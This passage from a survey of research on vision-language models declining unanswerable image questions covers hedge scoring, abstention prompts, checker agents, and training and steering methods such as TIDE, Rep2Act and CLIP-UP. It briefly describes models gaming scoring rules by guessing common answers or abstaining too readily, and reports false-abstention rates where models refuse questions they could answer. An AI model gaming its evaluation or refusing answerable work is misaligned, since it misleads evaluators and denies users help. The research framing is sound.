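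People disagree about how much confidence a given wording expresses. In an example from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how sure various sentences sound. Their ratings ran from 45 to 65 out of 100 for a sentence with "it might have been", and from 70 to 85 for a plain statement with no hedge. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to put numbers on 11 expressions. The models ranked them in the same order as people do, but gave "possible" an average of about 51%, compared with 37% for people. Under the repaired rule, a correct "possibly coffee" would therefore earn 0.76 using the models' average and 0.60 using people's.

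A model may also interpret a hedge differently from how it uses one. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), GPT-4o's "very likely" corresponded to an average probability of 36% on science questions, well below its "I think" at 71%. A scorer could assign probabilities to hedges separately for each model, but users would still understand "very likely" in the ordinary sense, so human interpretations are the better standard.

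Eikema and colleagues instead compare how sure an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it when asked repeatedly. A score of 1 means that the two match, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. The score measures whether a model reports its own doubt, so a model that said "coffee" every time and sounded certain could score 1 even if the image didn't justify that answer.

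### Scoring the lidded cup

Suppose the photographer knows the cup held coffee. Ten people look at the photograph and answer "What is in the cup?" Four write "coffee", three write "a hot drink" and three write "can't tell". The table shows the scores for four replies to the same question. The first column uses the harmonic mean, and the second and fourth use the repaired rule with a threshold of 75%. The fourth also counts anything the picture doesn't support as wrong.

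| Reply | Specificity | Hedge as probability | Share of annotators who agree | Hedge as probability, unsupported answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's coffee. | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −1.00 |
| It's likely coffee. | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.40 | −0.39 |
| It's a hot drink. | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −1.00 |
| I can't tell; the cup has a lid on. | No rule | 0.56 | 0.30 | **0.56** |

"It's coffee" ranks first or ties for first in three of the four columns. A model can exploit credit for specificity by naming the most common drink. Treating hedges as probabilities also rewards safe, vague statements made with full confidence. Partial credit for agreement again rewards copying annotators' guesses.

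Only the last column favours abstention. It penalises a hedged guess less than a confident one, but a model can't escape the penalty entirely by adding "perhaps". It is harsh on "a hot drink", which a paper cup with a lid does suggest. A model could also exploit this scoring by abstaining whenever something is partly covered, so a test also needs answerable questions about partly covered things.

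Test makers could soften this rule by deciding the most specific answer each picture supports. If they choose "a hot drink" for this cup, that answer would earn full credit and "a drink" would earn half, while "coffee" would still be wrong. This discourages both guessing and empty answers, but somebody has to decide for every picture.

For an inference such as recent rain, the test makers could ask several careful viewers for a probability and compare the model's hedge with their average. If the average is 85%, "very likely" matches it, while the squared error is 0.05 for "likely" and 0.14 for "possible". A plain "it has rained" has an error of 0.02, so understating the probability can be penalized more than leaving out the hedge. Counting how many viewers accept the claim would be less accurate, because ten people who each put the chance of rain at 85% might all accept it, making the target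 100%. With either target, a model can score well by predicting what viewers assume, even when they are all wrong.

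## Can models be made to decline without refusing questions they could answer?

Making a model abstain only on unanswerable questions is harder than making it abstain more often, because most remedies also make it decline more questions it could answer. Developers can change the prompt, add a second agent that checks answers, retrain the model, or give it an extra signal while it runs.

### Instructions to abstain

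Telling a model to reject images it can't classify is easy and sometimes works nearly perfectly. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) found that it worked this well on some natural images, but not on photographs of galaxies. In the first version of the study, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), six models sorted 3,000 photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and cars. The prompt told the models to reject any image that belonged to none of the categories, and 1,200 of the photographs did not belong. The largest Qwen 2.5 model rejected 98.6% of these and fewer than 2% of the photographs that did belong.

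The same approach was less reliable on heart recordings (ECGs). The models had to call each recording normal or abnormal and reject pictures of random lines. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 pictures of lines, but its precision of 36% implies that it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real ECGs. Qwen 2 7B, a smaller and older model than some of the others, almost never accepted a picture of lines or rejected a real ECG.

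The models sorted the galaxies into four shapes. Volunteers had already classified the same images, and their disagreement showed which ones were ambiguous. The models' accuracy fell as the volunteers' disagreement rose, and letting the models answer "unknown" barely helped. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models had too little knowledge of galaxies to recognise an ambiguous one.

They also found a way to predict this failure without labelled data. They had a model write 20 captions for each image and measured how much the captions differed in meaning. The captions varied more as the researchers added noise to everyday photographs, and the models tended to reject the images with the most varied captions. For galaxy images, the captions varied by about the same amount however much the volunteers disagreed.

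The wording and position of an instruction also affect how often models decline. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 900 unanswerable questions from MoHoBench. An instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstention recall from 34.7% to 65.0% when it came before the question, and to 79.9% when it came after. InternVL3-8B's recall was higher with the instruction before the question (65.4%) than after it (57.3%).

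On InternVL3-2B, a vaguer instruction, "If the following request should not be answered, refuse", worked better than the one about evidence (55.3% compared with 40.9%). It didn't mention the image, so at least part of the effect may come from encouraging refusal in general.

### A second agent that checks the answer

Madhusudhan and colleagues compared instructions with added checking on their benchmark MM-AQA. It has 2,079 items: 553 based on university-level science questions from MMMU and 1,526 based on questions about long documents. About half are unanswerable. They made these in four steps:

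1. A language model or a set of rules worked out what each original question depended on. For the science questions, this meant how much the answer relied on the picture.
2. They chose one of 22 changes to remove that support. If the picture was essential, they masked, cropped, blurred or darkened it. Otherwise they changed the text, for example by removing a condition. In documents, they hid pages, altered numbers, added contradictory captions or moved a question to a year the document didn't cover.
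3. Two VLMs checked each altered item. The researchers discarded it if both models could justify an answer and kept it if both found it unanswerable. People reviewed the disagreements.
4. Three people checked a sample of 200 items from each part.

The third step removed 12% of the science items and 17% of the document items. The checking models came from the same family as the tested ones, so both may have missed the same things.

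In the two-agent system, one copy of the model answers and another approves the answer or replaces it with "I don't know". The table shows results on the science questions. Its "wrong" and "false abstention" columns were calculated from the published rates. The strong instruction stated consequences for wrong answers.

| Model and setup | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | False abstention | Abstention recall |
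|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, default | 60.7% | 39% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong instruction | 59.7% | 36% | 5% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, second agent | 38.2% | 12% | 50% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5, default | 68.3% | 30% | 1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, strong instruction | 61.8% | 27% | 11% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5, second agent | 53.6% | 24% | 22% | 61.7% |

When a second agent checked its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined half of the questions it should have answered. But many of its original answers to those questions were wrong, and the checker removed about two-thirds of the errors. If 10% of questions were unanswerable, the checker would give higher effective reliability than the strong instruction whenever the penalty c is above about 0.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 1.5 for GPT-5. Judging the checker only by the loss of accuracy therefore underrates it, at least on questions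 this hard.

Letting the two agents revise the answer for up to three rounds didn't help Claude. Its abstention recall was 77.8%, lower than with a single check, and its accuracy was almost the same. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained nothing from checking itself, and its best adapted Matthews correlation fell from 0.111 without a second agent to about zero with one.

An alternative without a second agent did better on the science questions. When prompted to reason about whether the evidence was available before answering, Claude got 64.3% of answerable questions right and abstained on 62.8% of unanswerable ones. On documents, the same prompt gave an abstention recall of 82.8%, but accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 67.3% by default.

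### TIDE: training on the wrong picture

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* proposes TIDE, a two-stage training method that addresses mirages by adding the missing kinds of input to the training data.

The first trains only the module that connects the visual encoder to the language model. For each question, the method compares the right image, or set of images, with four wrong ones. If s₀ is the similarity between the question and the right image, and s₁ to s₄ are its similarities to the wrong ones, the loss is

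$$-\log \frac{e^{s_0/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{s_k/0.2}}$$

If all five similarities are equal, the loss is log 5, or 1.61. If the similarity is 0.6 for the right image and 0.2 for the others, the loss falls to 0.43. This stage involves no answers, so the model can't learn to decline from it.

The second stage freezes the connecting module and trains a small set of added weights in the language model. Each of 3,000 questions appears four times:

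- with the right image, where the target is the answer
- with a black image, where the target reply says that the image is blank
- with a wrong image from the same subject area, where the target reply says that it doesn't show what the question asks about
- with a wrong image from another subject area, where the target is that same reply.

The researchers used this recipe in 15 training runs on ten models. Mirage rates on black and wrong images ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs that differed only in their random seed, the results were:

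| Image given with the question | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other subject area | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same subject area | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images from the same area remain the hardest cases because the model has to notice, for instance, that a chest X-ray isn't the one the question describes.

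False abstention in the four Qwen runs ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. An InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate of all 15 runs, 2.9%, but it wrongly declined 44.3% of valid questions. Its accuracy fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

Much of this variation seems to come from how readily each model declines. In one Qwen run, making the first word of the decline message less likely cut false abstention on development questions from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose less, from 6.0% to 10.3%. A developer can thus adjust the balance between these two errors after training.

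TIDE also compared well with simpler remedies on the same model. Instructing the model to abstain gave a mirage rate of 7.0% but a false abstention rate of 38.0%. Asking it to judge first whether the image supported the question reduced mirages to 0.8%, but it declined 71.4% of valid questions. Using a separate image-text matching model to reject mismatched inputs worked about as well as TIDE on both measures. But TIDE answered 45.4% of valid questions correctly, compared with 38.4% with the matching model, which can only discard answers.

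The first stage may not be necessary. The second stage alone gave a mirage rate of 6.1% and a false abstention rate of 22.2% on the development questions, about as good as the run above before its adjustment.

### Refusals that also answer

More conventional training can raise abstention further. Suresh and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 MoHoBench examples, either by showing them good replies (supervised fine-tuning) or by teaching them to prefer good replies over bad ones. Supervised fine-tuning raised abstention recall to between 87.7% and 94.9% without any instruction. One preference method, ORPO, did nearly as well, but another, SimPO, never exceeded 38.9%.

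After ORPO training, up to 33.2% of InternVL3-2B's replies were contradictory, containing both a refusal and an attempt to answer. For the lidded cup, such a reply might say that the contents aren't visible and then describe the coffee.

None of the trained models refused a request to describe an image, and their scores on MMMU barely changed. These are weak checks for false abstention, because a request for a description doesn't resemble the questions used in training. A better check would be to ask matching questions about the same photographs, such as what is in an open cup as well as a closed one.

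### Deciding before answering

He and Chen's Rep2Act tries to make a model's internal signal of missing evidence control its reply. The model first writes a token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then its reasoning, and then either an answer or an explanation of what is missing. The choice between A and U combines two estimates:

$$P(\text{A}) = \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{activations}}(\text{A}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{token}}(\text{A})$$

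The first comes from a classifier applied to the activations just before the reply, and the second comes from the model's own probabilities for the two tokens. If the result is at least 0.5, the method inserts A; otherwise, it inserts U.

Training adds two main penalties to the usual loss. The first applies unless the correct token scores higher than the wrong one by a set margin. The second applies unless the correct reasoning and answer are clearly more probable after the correct token than after the wrong one, and is meant to prevent the model from writing U and then answering anyway.

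On VAD-R, He and Chen report that Qwen2.5-VL-3B's action accuracy (how often it correctly chose to answer or abstain) rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. It reached 73.0% with neither penalty and about 78% with only one. Accuracy on three ordinary visual tests fell by less than half a point.

Those tests don't show the full downside of the training. The balance of errors on VAD-R implies that the trained model wrongly declined about 14% of answerable questions, while the original model declined none. If 10% of a user's questions were unanswerable, Rep2Act would prevent about seven unsupported answers per 100 questions but cause about 12 needless refusals. Some of those refusals would replace wrong answers, since VAD-R's answerable questions are also difficult.

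### Steering with sparse features

Hasanov and colleagues change a model's activations without retraining it. Their method, Dr. No, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared cases in which LLaVA-1.6 correctly abstained with cases in which it correctly answered, and picked three features typical of each. While the model reads the prompt, they adjust its activations h as follows:

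$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_{\text{abstain}} - v_{\text{answer}})$$

Each v is the sum of the directions for its three features, and α sets the strength. The gate g, between 0 and 1, is larger when the abstention features are already active, which is meant to limit the effect on answerable questions.

On UNK-VQA, steering with sparse autoencoder features raised abstention recall from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two rose only from 35.2% to 38.7%. Steering with ordinary activations raised it to 38.2%, so the sparse features added little.

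The gains in dual accuracy on MM-UPD depended on what was wrong with the question:

| What makes the question unanswerable | No change | Dr. No | Best confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong image | 53.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| Options that don't fit the question | 37.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Correct option missing | 24.6% | 30.2% | 41.3% |

The last column shows the best result from discarding answers when one of six confidence measures was low. Dr. No beats this result only when the image is wrong. The examples used to find the features included questions with the correct option removed, so a lack of such examples can't explain the poor result in the last row.

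### Adding a signal from another model

*CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) instead uses a signal from CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text as lists of numbers, so that matching pairs have similar lists. CLIP-UP multiplies the image's list by the question's list, number by number. A small trained layer turns the result into one extra input for the VLM, whose weights stay the same. For multiple-choice questions, CLIP-UP does this for the question combined with each option. If none of the combinations match the image well, the question is probably unanswerable.

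On MM-UPD, InternVL3-8B's dual accuracy was 77.6% with CLIP-UP and 70.4% with the best prompt, even though that prompt had the unfair advantage of being worded for the kind of flaw in each question. With CLIP-UP, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 89.0% to 84.1% for InternVL3-8B and from 78.6% to 61.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Vardi and colleagues argue that the models had previously answered some of these questions correctly by eliminating unlikely options, so part of the drop may not reflect worse vision.

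Most of CLIP-UP's improvement may not depend on the match between image and text. LLaVA-1.5-7B reached a dual accuracy of 45.3% when it received the same learned input for every question, compared with 51.2% with full CLIP-UP and 4.9% for the unmodified model without extra instructions.

The signal's strength can be adjusted. *CLIP-UP* reports that mixing the signal with 30% random noise raised LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions from 59.7% to 62.3% but lowered its dual accuracy to 47.4%.

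CLIP-UP is less suited to the question "What is in the cup?" when the cup has a lid. The question matches the bus stop photograph well because the photograph shows a cup. A measure of overall match is better at detecting a question about a dog that isn't there than one about something hidden inside a visible object.

### Describing the image before reading the text

Sometimes an unsupported claim comes from text supplied with the picture, such as a caption or a search result. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested whether models do better if they describe the image first. Their method uses two calls to the same model:

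1. The model receives the image and the question, but not the accompanying text, and writes a description with a confidence level.
2. The model receives the question, the description and the text, and writes the final answer. The prompt tells it to prefer a confident description if the text contradicts it.

The main test used 499 images of strange scenes, each with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when it received everything together and 84.2% with the two-step method, which withholds the text from the first call. It still scored 63.7% when the first call included the text, so withholding the text accounts for only part of the improvement.

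The method doesn't help every model. Qwen3-Instruct's score fell from 77.8% to 68.0%. Results also depended on which model wrote the false text. Gemini wrote the original sentences. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with everything together and 85.0% with two steps. Three other models did worse with two steps on these images, including Gemini 2.5, which fell from 89% to 85%.

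These questions all have visible answers, so the experiment tests resistance to misleading text, not abstention. When the image hides the answer, the second prompt lets the model rely on the text. If a caption said that the cup held coffee, the model's final answer could be "coffee", even if the first description correctly said that a lid hid the contents. To stay within the visible evidence, the model would have to attribute the coffee to the caption.

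### Which gains transfer?

A remedy is more useful if it also works on kinds of missing evidence that its training didn't include. The table shows some of the available tests.

| Training | New test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TIDE's second stage, nine subject areas | Black and wrong images in the tenth area | 9.0% mirages, compared with 8.5% for TIDE trained on all ten |
| TIDE, ten subject areas | Black and wrong images with questions from MMStar, another benchmark | Mirages: 38.0% → 5.2% |
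| Declining unanswerable questions about the right image | Black and wrong images | Mirages: 44.7% → 77.3% |
| Rep2Act on VAD-R | TUBench | Action accuracy: 53.3% → 56.8% |
| Rep2Act on VAD-R | UNK-VQA | Action accuracy: 50.6% → 55.4% |

TIDE transfers well to new subjects as long as the problem is still a black or wrong image. On MMStar, its accuracy with the right images stayed about the same (56.7% compared with 56.3%). But these results don't show that it would help when the image is the right one but a lid hides the answer. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models depend on what an image shows, TIDE made no clear difference.

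The third row is another reason for doubt. In that experiment, the researchers kept TIDE's decline message but trained the model on questions that the right image couldn't answer, instead of on black and wrong images. The model produced more mirages after training than before, so learning to decline one kind of unanswerable question didn't teach it to decline the other.

One result suggests that TIDE might generalise further. Its training included no blurred images, but when the researchers blurred valid pictures, a model trained with only the second stage went from declining 22.2% of questions to declining 74.8%. The additional refusals are desirable only where the blur makes the question unanswerable.

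Rep2Act's improvements on new benchmarks are small, and the trained model is only slightly better than a fixed rule. Always answering would give an action accuracy of 51.1% on TUBench, and always abstaining would give about 54% on UNK-VQA. He and Chen emphasise that the model's average F1 on TUBench, 53.3%, is higher than GPT-4o's, but a model that abstained on every question would score about 66%.

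Instructions don't require training examples, but their effect also depends on why a question is unanswerable. Madhusudhan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MM-AQA with the strong instruction and step-by-step reasoning. It abstained on 78.5% of science questions reworded to be unanswerable, but on only 26.2% of those with part of the picture masked or cropped. In documents, it detected 86.4% of cases with removed evidence and 37.6% of those with contradictory evidence. A model that abstains reliably when a page is missing may still guess when only the crucial part of an image is covered.
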